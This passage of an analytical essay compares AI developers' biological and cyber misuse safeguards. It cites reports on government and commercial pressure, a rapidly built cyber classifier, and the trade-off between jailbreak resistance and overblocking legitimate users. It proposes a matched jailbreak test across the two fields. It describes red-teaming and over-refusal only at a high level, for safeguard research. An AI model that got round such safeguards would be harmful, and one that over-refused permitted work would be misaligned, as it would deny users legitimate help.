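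In February 2026, more than 100 researchers backed controls on data that could help AI design dangerous viruses, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). In a survey that Bettelheim and Owens describe, 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought AI already meaningfully raised the risk of biological weapons or would within two to three years. Such pressure can't have caused safeguards that already existed, but it may help keep them in place.

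The most forceful government action so far was about cyber misuse. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about Fable 5 with senior officials before the June order. Anthropic had a new cyber classifier ready within 18 days, so pressure can speed up work on a category of misuse. But that classifier targeted one reported technique, and Anthropic had built Fable 5's main cyber safeguards before the government stepped in.

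Customers often push against stricter safeguards. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI executives told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, so as not to block health researchers. It also says OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, but it is unclear what that change involved, because The Next Web still listed GPT-5 as High for biological risk in 2026. Commercial pressure probably weakens biological safeguards, and it doesn't explain why they are stronger than safeguards against other misuse.

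### Which explanations the evidence can separate

Developers built strong filters for some subjects and not others, and the evidence is good enough to identify this as the immediate cause in several systems. It also shows that the difference between information and actions can't account for the gap in FAR.AI's test, but it is much less useful for explaining why developers chose biology first.

Work on biological safeguards started early, outsiders warned about the risk, and overblocking did little harm. These factors all favoured biology at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The companies' published reasons emphasise the severity of a biological attack. This emphasis is probably sincere, but a company would have less reason to mention that biologists are a small share of its customers.

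Cyber safeguards since 2026 offer a partial test of why biological safeguards are usually stronger, because companies now treat hacking as a top priority while it still overlaps heavily with ordinary work. If priority matters most, cyber safeguards should become as strong as biological ones and stay that way, but if the harm from overblocking matters most, they should match them only while companies are willing to turn away many legitimate users.

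So far, both seem to matter. GPT-6 Astra resisted OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but it is of little use to defenders who need an exploit to prove a flaw is real, unless they have special access. Anthropic likewise gave Fable 5 an unusually large safety margin for cyber, then let users of later models search source code for flaws.

A better test would have the same experts try to jailbreak one model in both biology and cyber, with the classifiers set to block the same share of legitimate requests in each field. If the biology safeguards still took much longer to jailbreak, the companies' tolerance for false positives couldn't be the reason. No developer or institute appears to have published such a test.
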